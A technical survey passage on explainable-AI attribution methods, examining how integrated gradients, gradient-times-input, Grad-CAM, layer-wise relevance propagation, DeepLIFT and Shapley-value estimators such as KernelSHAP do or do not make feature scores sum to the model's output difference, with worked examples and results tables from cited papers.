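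These rates assume that the gradient changes smoothly, but in a ReLU network it jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids these jumps by using a graph network whose output is a polynomial in its inputs. Gauss–Legendre integration, which chooses both the positions and weights of its points, is exact with $m$ points for polynomials up to degree $2m - 1$. The paper's four-block network has gradients of degree at most 15 along the path, so eight points reduce the gap to rounding error. The network's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of a standard network's on all five benchmarks.

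For ordinary networks, the user has to find a sufficient number of steps by trial. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking the sum and adding steps if it is off. Later papers document their choices for several kinds of model:

- *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides an image model's output change among routes through the network.
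- Sanocki and Zavadlav (2026), in *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks*, explain predicted properties of porous crystals.
- *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) and *XU-RS* (2026) apply integrated gradients to language models.

| Source | Model | Steps | Gap or convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundararajan and colleagues | Several deep networks | 20–300 | Within 5% |
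| Sundararajan and colleagues | Translation network | 100–1,000 | No separate figure |
| *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* | Image model | 64 | Below 1% from 8 steps |
| Sanocki and Zavadlav | Crystal model (CGCNN version) | 256 | Within 5% for 96.4% of crystals |
| Sanocki and Zavadlav | Same | 512 | Within 5% for 99.2% of crystals |
| *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* | Falcon, Llama, Mistral | 500 | Little change beyond this |
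| *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* | Qwen | 1,000 | Slower and more variable |
| *XU-RS* | Language model | 512 for 123 baselines, 2,048 for five | No figure |

Software defaults and limits are well below the language-model step counts in the table. Captum is a library for PyTorch models, and its *Integrated Gradients* page gives a default of 50 Gauss–Legendre steps. The function reports the gap only on request. Seldon's example for its Alibi library also uses 50 Gauss–Legendre steps. Google Cloud recommends starting at 50 steps and adding more until the sum is close enough, but accepts at most 100. A comparison that relies on defaults may therefore penalise integrated gradients for an error that more computation would remove.

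The gap can be zero even when the scores contain step error, because errors in different features can cancel. For $x_1^2 - x_2^2$, ten left-hand steps give (0.9, −0.9) instead of (1, −1), yet the gap is zero. Comparing the scores themselves at two step counts is safer. Sanocki and Zavadlav do this, and accept a score as stable if it changes by no more than 5% plus a small fixed allowance. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* also compares rankings, and reports that the lists of top routes at 64 and 512 steps overlapped by more than 0.9 on the vast majority of images.

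Relative gaps also need care when the output difference is close to zero, because even a tiny absolute error then gives a large relative gap. Some methods also have numerical errors beyond the step error. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) follows a path whose direction has no simple formula, so it estimates the direction from neighbouring points. The error in this estimate also shrinks as the steps get smaller.

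Some gaps in methods called integrated gradients are structural rather than numerical. Sanocki and Zavadlav mainly use a "conditional" version, which moves one building block of the crystal from its baseline to its actual value while all the others keep their actual values. By the proof above, the block's score equals the change in output when that block alone goes back to its baseline. This is an occlusion score, so the sum of the blocks' scores has the same structural gap as occlusion. Sanocki and Zavadlav warn that the scores are not additive.

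### Gradient-times-input

A plain gradient is measured in output per unit of input, so there is no total its scores should sum to. Users can run into the same problem by accident with integrated gradients in Captum, where the `multiply_by_inputs` option controls whether the averaged gradient is multiplied by input minus baseline. With the option off, the scores need not sum to the output difference.

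Gradient-times-input scores have the same units as the model output but often don't sum to it. For $f = x_1^2 + x_2$ at (1, 1), the scores are (2, 1), which sum to 3 instead of 2. This gap comes from the method itself, because the gradient at the input is already exact. Multiplicative rescaling changes the scores to (1.33, 0.67), so $x_1$ still gets twice the score of $x_2$, whereas integrated gradients gives them equal scores.

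If $f$ is quadratic, there is an exact formula for the gap. Let $d = x - x'$, let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives, and multiply the gradient by $d$. Then

$$g = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d.$$

The diagonal entries of $H$ describe how the output curves in each feature, and the off-diagonal entries describe interactions between features. The gap of −1 comes from curvature in $x_1^2 + x_2$ and from an interaction in $x_1x_2$. The overshoot grows with the number of interacting features. With a baseline of zero, the attributions for a product of $k$ features sum to $k$ times the product's value.

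Saturation has the opposite effect. If the output rises steeply and then levels off, the gradient at the input is too small, and the scores sum to less than the output difference. In the one-feature example from the first section, the gradient at the input is zero, so the score is also zero. The gap is then the whole output difference, and multiplicative rescaling is undefined.

Linear models have no curvature or interactions, so their scores sum to $f(x) - f(0)$. Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretations*, show that gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT are equivalent on linear models. A linear test model therefore can't show which method is better.

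Gradient-times-input is also complete for ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that units add to their inputs). Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies every unit's value by $\alpha$, so $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$ gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = f(x),$$

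and $f(0) = 0$, so the right side is the output difference from a baseline of zeros. The gradient is also constant along the line from zero to $x$, which means that gradient-times-input and integrated gradients give the same scores. Feng and colleagues credit Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth with the proof that one gradient evaluation is enough for such networks.

A single bias can stop gradient-times-input scores from summing to the output. For $\max(0, 2x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 1), gradient-times-input gives (2, −1), which sums to the output of 1. With a bias of −0.5, the function becomes $\max(0, 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5)$ and the output falls to 0.5, but the scores are still (2, −1). Integrated gradients gives (1, −0.5), because the unit is active on only half of the path.

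The result for bias-free networks also requires a baseline of zeros. Many image networks receive pixels with the average colour subtracted, so zero represents a uniform grey image, not a black one. Comparisons between gradient-times-input and integrated gradients should use the same baseline for both methods, expressed in the network's own input scale.

### SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. This makes heatmaps less grainy, but the scores still need not sum to any particular total, even after multiplication by the input. For $x_1^2 + x_2$, the noise averages out and the scores are again (2, 1), with the same gap. Google Cloud offers SmoothGrad as an option inside integrated gradients. With this option, if the noise has the same distribution at every point of the path, the scores sum to the average output over noisy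 copies of the input minus the average output over noisy copies of the baseline.

Grad-CAM works on a network's feature maps, small grids that record where in the image a learned pattern appears. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class logit with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heatmap, which software then enlarges to the size of the image.

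Before the negative values disappear, these scores can have an exact total. Suppose the network averages each feature map over its $P$ locations and then applies a linear layer. If $A_{kp}$ is the value of map $k$ at location $p$, the logit is

$$b + \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k}\sum_{p} w_k A_{kp}.$$

The gradient for map $k$ is $w_k/P$ at every location, so location $p$ gets the score $\sum_k w_k A_{kp}/P$. These scores sum to the logit minus $b$. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for any model whose last part is linear plus a constant. In that case, occlusion and gradient-times-input give the same scores, which sum exactly to the output minus the constant. This generally no longer holds if the logit is converted to a probability.

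Even then, the baseline is a set of all-zero feature maps, which a black image does not usually produce. Unclipped Grad-CAM and integrated gradients with a black baseline can therefore both be complete and still have different sums.

The guarantee no longer holds if further nonlinear layers follow the feature maps. Kůr and colleagues bound the resulting gap using the curvature of those layers, but in their test with a nonlinear component, the overall bound was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the actual error, or more. Measuring the gap directly is therefore more informative.

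### Absolute values and clipped negatives

Grad-CAM isn't the only method whose users discard signs. Many heatmaps show absolute values, or only the positive scores. Suppose four locations have efficient scores that sum to 2:

| Scores | Values | Sum | After multiplicative rescaling to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | (3, 1, −1, −1) | 2 | (3, 1, −1, −1) |
| Negatives set to zero | (3, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | (1.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |
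| Absolute values | (3, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | (1, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |

If the negative scores sum to $-N$, clipping them to zero raises the total by $N$ and taking absolute values raises it by $2N$. Rescaling then restores the sum by shrinking the positive scores, which were correct before. If the output difference is negative, rescaling gives negative scores to the features that raised the output.

Adding signed scores together leaves their total unchanged. Feng and colleagues sum the scores of all the features of a graph node, and the same holds for summing the scores of a pixel's three colour channels. Taking absolute values in each channel first changes the total.

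The treatment of signs can also change which method ranks first. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, tested eight methods on a ResNet-50 image classifier by restoring or removing the highest-scoring pixels first. When they ranked pixels by absolute score, Blur-IG, which integrates gradients as a blurred copy of the image becomes sharp, came first and SmoothGrad came fourth. When they counted only positive scores, Blur-IG came fifth and SmoothGrad seventh.

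### Path methods with different totals

Two complete methods can have different totals, because completeness guarantees only that a method's scores sum to the difference in output between the two ends of its own path. Blur-IG starts from a blurred copy of the input, so its total is $f(x)$ minus the output for that copy. Murphy and Shrestha lowered the maximum blur from the software's default of 50 to 10 because it performed better, and this also changed the total.

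Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from a dataset, so the model's mean output on those baselines replaces $f(x')$ in the total. With few draws, this mean can differ from the mean over the whole dataset. The gap computed with the sampled mean measures integration error, while the gap computed with the whole-dataset mean also includes sampling error.

The method in *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) starts at the input and changes it step by step to bring the classifier's probabilities close to equal for all classes, instead of using a baseline image chosen in advance. The scores sum to the logit at the input minus the logit at the image where the process stops. That final image differs between inputs and may not reach equal probabilities, so Martino and Tschiatschek evaluate how close it comes separately from the gap.

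Murphy and Shrestha's own method, Reveal-IG, replaces single inputs with distributions. At each point of the path, it averages the model's output over random inputs. For images, each pixel value starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the network's normalised scale. By the end of the path, the mean is the pixel's actual value and the standard deviation is 0.25. A feature's score combines the effect of moving its mean with the effect of narrowing its spread. The scores sum to

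$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{end}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[f],$$

the average output under the final distribution minus the average under the initial one.

This total can be far from the standard one. For example, when the image settings are applied to $x_1^2 + x_2$ with input (1, 1), the average of $x_1^2$ goes from 1 at the start to $1 + 0.25^2 = 1.0625$ at the end, and the average of $x_2$ goes from 0 to 1. The scores are therefore (0.0625, 1), which total 1.0625 instead of the standard 2. Feature $x_1$ gets almost nothing because its square already averaged 1 before the method introduced its value.

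Multiplicative rescaling to the standard total would give (0.12, 1.88). Integrated gradients and Reveal-IG both assign $x_2$ a score of 1, but rescaling nearly doubles it. The rescaled scores no longer explain the change in average output. They don't explain the standard output difference either, because $x_1$ should get 1 for that.

Murphy and Shrestha therefore measure Reveal-IG's gap against its own endpoints. Their ablation plots show the gap closing with more computation for eight ImageNet images on the ResNet-50 and 20 inputs to a small network trained on California house prices. The plots don't set a tolerance, so users still need to check the gap on their own model. The main image experiments used 50 steps with 10 random samples each, which took about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 0.165 seconds for integrated gradients with 50 steps.

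A user who wants a more conventional total can change the endpoint instead of rescaling. With a final standard deviation close to zero, the average output at the end approaches $f(x)$, and the total becomes $f(x)$ minus the mean output over a distribution of baselines. But this made the explanations worse in Murphy and Shrestha's tests. Reducing the final standard deviation from 0.25 to 1/256 lowered the result on the pixel test that used only positive scores from 0.234 to 0.124.

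## Relevance propagation: conserving the total from layer to layer

Integrated gradients guarantees only the sum of the final scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is designed to keep the same sum in every layer as it works back from the output. Bach and colleagues call the amount each neuron receives its relevance.

### The basic rule and the epsilon rule

Suppose neuron $i$ adds up the activations $a_j$ of the layer below with weights $w_{ij}$. Input $j$ contributes $z_{ij} = w_{ij}a_j$, and the neuron's sum is $z_i = \sum_j z_{ij}$. The basic rule splits the neuron's relevance $R_i$ in proportion to these contributions:

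$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{z_{ij}}{z_i}\,R_i.$$

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) proves conservation by swapping the order of two sums. Adding up $R_j$ over all inputs $j$ gives $\sum_i R_i \sum_j z_{ij}/z_i$, and the inner sum equals 1, which leaves $\sum_i R_i$. An activation function such as ReLU has one input and one output, so it passes its relevance on unchanged.

Two things disturb this in practice. Most neurons also have a bias, which contributes to $z_i$ but has no input below it. And if $z_i$ is close to zero, the division produces enormous scores. The epsilon rule limits this by moving the denominator away from zero:

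$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{z_{ij}}{z_i + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_i)}\,R_i,$$

where $z_i$ now includes the bias.

A neuron with weighted inputs of 2 and −1 and a bias of 1 has an activation of 2. If its relevance is also 2 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the denominator is 2.5, so the inputs receive 1.6 and −0.8. The bias absorbs 0.8 and epsilon absorbs 0.4. These four amounts sum to 2, but the layer below receives only 0.8.

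Multiplying the input scores by 2/0.8 restores the total and gives (4, −2). The inputs now have the relevance that belonged to the bias and to epsilon. With both inputs at zero, the neuron would output 1 because of its bias, so the inputs account for an output difference of 1, not 2. Rescaling the scores to sum to 1 gives (2, −1), which are the weighted inputs.

Lowering $\varepsilon$ reduces the share of relevance it absorbs, but that share can be large at settings people use. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026), which explains a weather model, sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.25. A neuron with $z_i = 1$ then loses a fifth of its relevance, and ten such layers in a row would leave about 11%.

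### What happens to the bias's share

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) lists three treatments of the bias. The user can let the bias keep its share of the relevance, as Bach and colleagues did by counting it as an extra neuron. The user can also divide that share equally among the inputs, or exclude the bias from the calculation. The table applies these treatments to the example neuron with $\varepsilon = 0$, along with two versions of the alpha-beta rule. This rule divides $\alpha$ times the relevance among the positive contributions and $-\beta$ times the relevance among the negative ones, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$ (*Playing the Network Backward*, 2026).

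| Treatment | First input | Second input | Bias | Sum of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias keeps its share | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bias share divided equally | 2.5 | −0.5 | – | 2 |
| Bias excluded | 4 | −2 | – | 2 |
| Alpha-beta rule (1, 0) | 1.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Alpha-beta rule (2, 1) | 2.67 | −2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

Every row sums to 2 once the bias is included.

Dividing the bias equally among the inputs is additive rescaling applied to a single neuron, and it has the same flaw because an input with a weight of zero would get part of the bias. Excluding the bias is multiplicative rescaling. If the weighted inputs were 2 and −1.9 and the bias were 1.9, the activation would still be 2, but the scores would be 40 and −38.

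Another option is to report the bias as a separate term. CAFE, the method introduced in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gives each feature a positive and a negative score, and gives all biases together one score of each sign. The completeness proof covers features and biases together. Separate bias scores let a user see when a prediction depends mainly on the biases and hardly on the input. An earlier method, Bias Back-propagation, instead assigns the effects of biases to the input features.

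CAFE also has a setting for how much weight it gives effects that cancel out. Dejl and colleagues measured infidelity, the mean squared error between the output changes the scores predict and the model's actual output changes. With the setting at zero, CAFE and LRP had practically the same infidelity on small neural networks for all seven datasets. At 0.5, CAFE's infidelity on a dataset of home-equity loans fell from 14.52 to 11.89. Reporting the biases separately made no difference to the feature scores' accuracy, so the gain came from the treatment of cancelling effects.

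### DeepLIFT and differences from a reference

DeepLIFT avoids the bias problem by also running the network on a baseline and propagating the differences between the two runs. A bias has the same value in both runs, so it drops out. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as similar to the epsilon rule, except that it divides the change in output in proportion to the changes in the inputs. At an activation function, the rule multiplies by the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input. This gives summation-to-delta at every neuron, and therefore for the whole network.

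For $\max(0, 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5)$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the sum inside the ReLU rises by 1, from −0.5 to 0.5, and the output rises by 0.5. The multiplier is therefore 0.5, which gives scores of (1, −0.5), the same as integrated gradients. Basic LRP gives (2, −1) and assigns the remaining −0.5 to the bias.

The difference is greater for the saturated model from the first section, $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$. The ReLU outputs zero there, so LRP assigns all the relevance to the final bias and none to $x$. No factor can rescale that zero score to 1. From the baseline $x = 0$ to $x = 2$, the ReLU's input falls by 2 and its output falls by 1, so the Rescale rule uses a multiplier of one half and gives $x$ the full output difference of 1.

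However, scores that satisfy summation-to-delta can still miss effects that cancel each other. Dejl and colleagues use the example $\max(0, 0.9x_1 - x_2)$, whose output is zero both at (1, 1) and at a baseline of zeros. The Rescale rule gives both features zero, although removing $x_2$ alone would raise the output to 0.9. The Shapley values are 0.45 and −0.45, which also sum to zero.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, extend the Rescale rule to chains in which one model's output becomes another model's input. Let $\psi_m$ be the score of an intermediate value $m$, let $\Delta_m$ be its change from the baseline, and let $\phi_{jm}$ be the part of that change attributed to feature $j$. The score of feature $j$ is then

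$$\psi_j = \sum_m \phi_{jm}\,\frac{\psi_m}{\Delta_m}.$$

Suppose a bank's model assigns a contribution of 6 to an applicant's credit score, which is 30 points above the baseline. If income added 40 points and debts removed 10, the rule multiplies both by 6/30, so income gets 8 and debts get −2. The credit agency can do this calculation without showing its model to the bank. Chen and colleagues prove that the scores at every stage of the chain sum to the final output difference if the method used for each model is efficient.

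Each step rescales the scores by multiplication, so a small $\Delta_m$ made up of large opposing parts still produces very large scores. If $\Delta_m$ is exactly zero, Chen and colleagues set the ratio to zero. They also calculate scores for each baseline separately and average them, whereas the original SHAP paper's version for neural networks used a single average input as the baseline. The two approaches have different totals when the model is nonlinear, because the output for an average input generally differs from the average output.

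### Why transformers break conservation

Transformers process text or images as a sequence of tokens, such as word fragments or image patches. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) treated gradient-times-input as a propagation rule and checked whether each transformer component conserves relevance.

In an attention layer, each token's new vector is a weighted average of vectors from all tokens. The weights also depend on the input, so the layer multiplies two quantities that both carry relevance. Gradient-times-input assigns the full relevance of a product to each factor, so it counts that relevance twice, as it did with $x_1x_2$ in the running example. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) proves that its propagation rule conserves relevance through addition but generally not through matrix multiplication.

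The attention weights come from the softmax function, which turns $N$ numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. If all $N$ numbers are zero, each weight is $1/N$. Achtibat and colleagues compare this to a hidden bias, because the output isn't zero when the input is.

Layer normalization subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the activations leaves the result almost unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is almost zero. Ali and colleagues show that the fraction of relevance that gradient-times-input keeps is

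$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero in the layer. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, only about a millionth of the relevance gets through.

Skip connections add a layer's input to its output. Propagating relevance back through this addition conserves the total, but it can produce large scores of opposite sign. If the two branches contribute 100 and −99, a relevance of 1 is split into 100 for one branch and −99 for the other.

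### Three repairs

Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance wherever two branches meet in an addition or a matrix product. If the branches' scores sum to $S_u$ and $S_v$ and the incoming relevance is $R$, they multiply the scores in branch $u$ by a common factor so that they sum to

$$R\,\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u| + |S_v|},$$

and do the same for branch $v$. Both sums then lie between 0 and $R$, which prevents the explosion. In the example above, the branches get 0.503 and 0.497 instead of 100 and −99. This means that the second branch, which lowered the result, now has positive relevance.

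The total in this method is 1 for the chosen class, not the model's output score. The final heatmap doesn't keep this total, because Chefer and colleagues multiply each attention map's relevance by its gradient, set negative products to zero, average over the attention heads and then combine the maps of all layers by matrix multiplication.

Ali and colleagues change the propagation rules instead of rescaling the result. They treat the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalization as constants, which makes attention and layer normalization linear, and then apply the basic rule. In software, this means blocking the gradient through these quantities and running gradient-times-input. Because the attention weights are held constant, a word gets no credit for directing attention towards other words. In their tests, the sum of the scores came much closer to the output than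 with plain gradient-times-input, but small gaps remained, probably because of bias terms.

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, also propagates relevance through the attention weights. For a product of two factors, it gives half the relevance to each, which matches the Shapley values with a baseline of zero. For layer normalization, it passes relevance through the division unchanged, as Ali and colleagues do. For the softmax function with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, it uses

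$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Bigl(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i\sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Bigr).$$

By design, this rule lets the hidden bias absorb relevance. With inputs (1, 0), the outputs are about (0.73, 0.27). If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the inputs receive 0.27 and 0, and the hidden bias keeps 0.73. Achtibat and colleagues argue that forcing this share back onto the inputs can make the scores unstable. For that reason, they left out of their comparison both the method of Chefer and colleagues and the one in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), which spreads the constant term equally over the inputs.

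Splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors conserves the total, but the result can depend on how the software groups the calculation. If the software calculates $abc$ as $(ab)c$, then $c$ gets half the relevance and $a$ and $b$ get a quarter each. Calculating it as $a(bc)$ gives half to $a$ instead.

### Later changes

Recent work has mostly kept the same treatment of layer normalization. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) both pass relevance through these layers unchanged. The Aurora paper also divides relevance equally between the branches of a skip connection, which keeps relevance from exploding but gives a branch half of it even if that branch contributed almost nothing.

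Researchers agree less about how to handle attention. *Playing the Network Backward* and Nishankar and colleagues follow Ali and colleagues in holding the attention weights fixed. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares this approach with AttnLRP and notes that the softmax rule no longer applies when the weights are fixed, because no relevance reaches the softmax.

Other papers have looked for relevance that earlier methods missed. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the layers between them. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that existing methods violate conservation because they ignore positional encoding, which represents each token's position in the sequence.

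Nishankar and colleagues' method, HiLRP, extends LRP to image transformers that merge patches as they go deeper. It sorts their operations into four types, each with a conserving rule. Its software stops if it finds a normalization layer without a rule, because one such layer can reduce the relevance to zero without an error message. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies rules at a lower level, to each operation in the recorded computation graph, so it doesn't need a separate implementation for each architecture.

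### Does conservation itself improve the scores?

A method that conserves more relevance usually also divides it differently, so a better test result could come from either change. Several experiments help separate the two effects.

Nishankar and colleagues compared the AttnLRP softmax rule with fixed attention weights. The softmax rule kept 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 for fixed weights, but it located the object better on a standard image transformer. They also extended AttnLRP to five newer networks, using plain gradients wherever AttnLRP had no rule. The next table compares this extension with HiLRP. "Sum" is the total relevance at the input divided by the output score, so a value of 1 means the total is conserved exactly. "Pointing" is the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object.

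| Network | Extended AttnLRP: sum | Extended AttnLRP: pointing | HiLRP: sum | HiLRP: pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

On Swin-B, scores with about three times the correct total located the object slightly more often than HiLRP's. On the other four networks, scores that summed to zero still located it in 80% to 93% of images. HiLRP guarantees conservation only in the layers that process tokens. Its rules for the first layers lose relevance, so its scores at the pixels are far from exact, with sums as low as 0.13.

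In Achtibat and colleagues' experiments on an image transformer, the rule for linear layers mattered much more than the treatment of attention. They removed image patches in order of relevance and measured the area between the curves for least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first removal. With fixed attention weights, the transformer scored 2.53 under the epsilon rule and 6.06 under the gamma rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. Replacing the fixed attention weights with AttnLRP as well raised the score only to 6.19. On the language model LLaMa 2, however, AttnLRP scored 10.93 on Wikipedia text, against 7.85 with fixed attention weights, even though its softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance.

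Ali and colleagues tested their two rules separately. Starting with an empty input, they added tokens from most to least relevant and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. For graph transformers, they added nodes instead.

| Rule | Film reviews (SST-2) | Tweets (emotions) | Digits (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.942 |
| Fixed attention weights | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.942 |
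| Fixed normalization | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.948 |

Most of the improvement came from the normalization rule, which also corrects the largest loss of relevance. But on the digits, the sums of the gradient-times-input scores were almost anticorrelated with the model's output, and correcting them raised the result by only 0.006. Scores can therefore rank features well even when their total is badly wrong.

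Nishankar and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between several methods and sampled Shapley values on 50 images. On the Swin-T network, integrated gradients reached only 0.192, although it satisfies efficiency, as Shapley values do. Grad-CAM reached 0.515 and HiLRP 0.528.

### Correcting each layer or only the final scores

Unlike multiplying the final scores by a positive factor, making corrections inside the network can change the scores' order and ratios, because the corrections affect some neurons or branches more than others.

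Suppose the output is the sum of two neurons, each with an activation of 2. The first gets all its activation from $x_1$. The second gets 1 from $x_2$ and 1 from its bias. The output is 4, and basic LRP gives $x_1$ a score of 2 and $x_2$ a score of 1.

| Correction | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| At each neuron | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Once at the end | 2.67 | 1.33 | 4 |

Correcting the scores at each neuron makes the two features look equally important. Correcting them once at the end keeps their ratio at 2 to 1 but increases both scores. With a baseline of zeros, the bias alone produces an output of 1. The difference from the baseline output is therefore 3, so the uncorrected scores were already right.

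With layer normalization, the correction has to be made inside the network rather than to the final scores. Suppose a relevance of 2 splits equally between a skip connection to one token and a branch with layer normalization to another. Plain gradient-times-input gives the first token 1 and the second about 0.000001. Doubling both scores at the end restores the sum but leaves the second token with almost nothing. Changing the propagation rule at the normalization layer gives both tokens 1.

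Correcting the total inside the network has the same effect as correcting it at the end only if the correction multiplies all the relevance in a layer by the same positive factor and no relevance bypasses that layer. This matters for methods that deliberately remove some of the relevance. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) keeps only the relevance of selected attention heads and rescales it to restore the layer's total, which reassigns the removed heads' share to the selected ones.

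Comparisons should therefore treat a method with corrections at each layer as different from its uncorrected version. Nishankar and colleagues record the sum of relevance at each stage of the network, which shows where relevance disappears. Also recording the bias and epsilon shares would show how much of the lost relevance a user could legitimately return to the inputs.

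## Perturbation and game-based methods: constraints, corrections and normalized values

Perturbation methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they cannot correct the total layer by layer as relevance propagation does. They can compute the total exactly from two runs, one on the input and one on the baseline, by taking the difference between the outputs. The methods differ in whether they use this difference to calculate the scores.

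### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values by starting at the baseline and switching the features to their actual values one at a time, in random order. Each feature gets the change in output at the moment it arrives. If $S_k$ is the set of the first $k$ features, the scores from one order sum to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[v(S_k) - v(S_{k-1})\bigr] = v(N) - v(\emptyset).$$

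Every intermediate output is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last outputs remain (a telescoping sum). These two outputs are the same for every order, so an average over any number of orders has the same total.

The cancellation works only if an intermediate output has the same value both times it appears. It fails if a program samples contributions for each feature separately. In the running example, $f = x_1x_2 + 2x_3$, the program might add $x_1$ only to coalitions with $x_2$, and $x_2$ only to coalitions with $x_1$. Both would then score 1 and the total would be 4. The cancellation also fails if the baseline is a distribution and the program draws new baseline inputs for every difference. In both cases, the error in the total is numerical and shrinks with more samples.

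Pairing each order with its reverse often improves the estimate. The order $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ gives (0, 1, 2, 0) and the reverse order gives (1, 0, 2, 0). Their average is (0.5, 0.5, 2, 0), the exact Shapley values. On three tabular datasets, Jethani and colleagues found that ordinary permutation sampling needed 300 to 1,000 model evaluations to match the accuracy of FastSHAP, their trained network, while a version with paired orders needed 200 to 500.

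### KernelSHAP's constraint

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, turns the estimation into a regression. It looks for scores such that adding up the scores of the features in a coalition predicts what the coalition earns. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) gives the problem as

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{\emptyset \neq S \neq N} w_S\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^n \phi_i = v(N),$$

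with weights proportional to

$$w_S = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

With all coalitions included, the solution is exactly the Shapley value. In practice, the program samples coalitions and solves the smaller problem. It computes a matrix $A$, which records how often each pair of features appears together in the sample, and a vector $b$, which records the average of $v(S)$ times each feature's presence. Without the constraint, the solution would be $A^{-1}b$. A Lagrange multiplier adds the constraint and gives

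$$\phi = A^{-1}b + g\,\frac{A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}A^{-1}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $g$ is the efficiency gap of the unconstrained solution and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Software can also replace the last score with $v(N)$ minus all the others and solve an ordinary regression for the rest. The result is the same.

The formula shows that the constraint is itself a form of rescaling. Imposing it gives the same scores as fitting without it, measuring the gap and distributing that gap among the features. If the regression includes all coalitions, $A$ stays the same when the features are reordered, so each feature gets $g/n$, which is additive rescaling. With a random sample of coalitions, the shares differ somewhat between features.

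For the running example with all coalitions, the results are:

| Scores | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression without the constraint | 0.385 | 0.385 | 1.885 | −0.115 | 2.538 |
| After multiplicative rescaling | 0.455 | 0.455 | 2.227 | −0.136 | 3 |
| After additive rescaling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The unconstrained regression puts every score too low by 0.115. Additive rescaling corrects this error because it adds the same amount to every score, so the null feature no longer has a negative score. With occlusion, additive rescaling gave the null feature a negative score. Multiplicative rescaling of the regression scores makes those of $x_3$ and $x_4$ worse.

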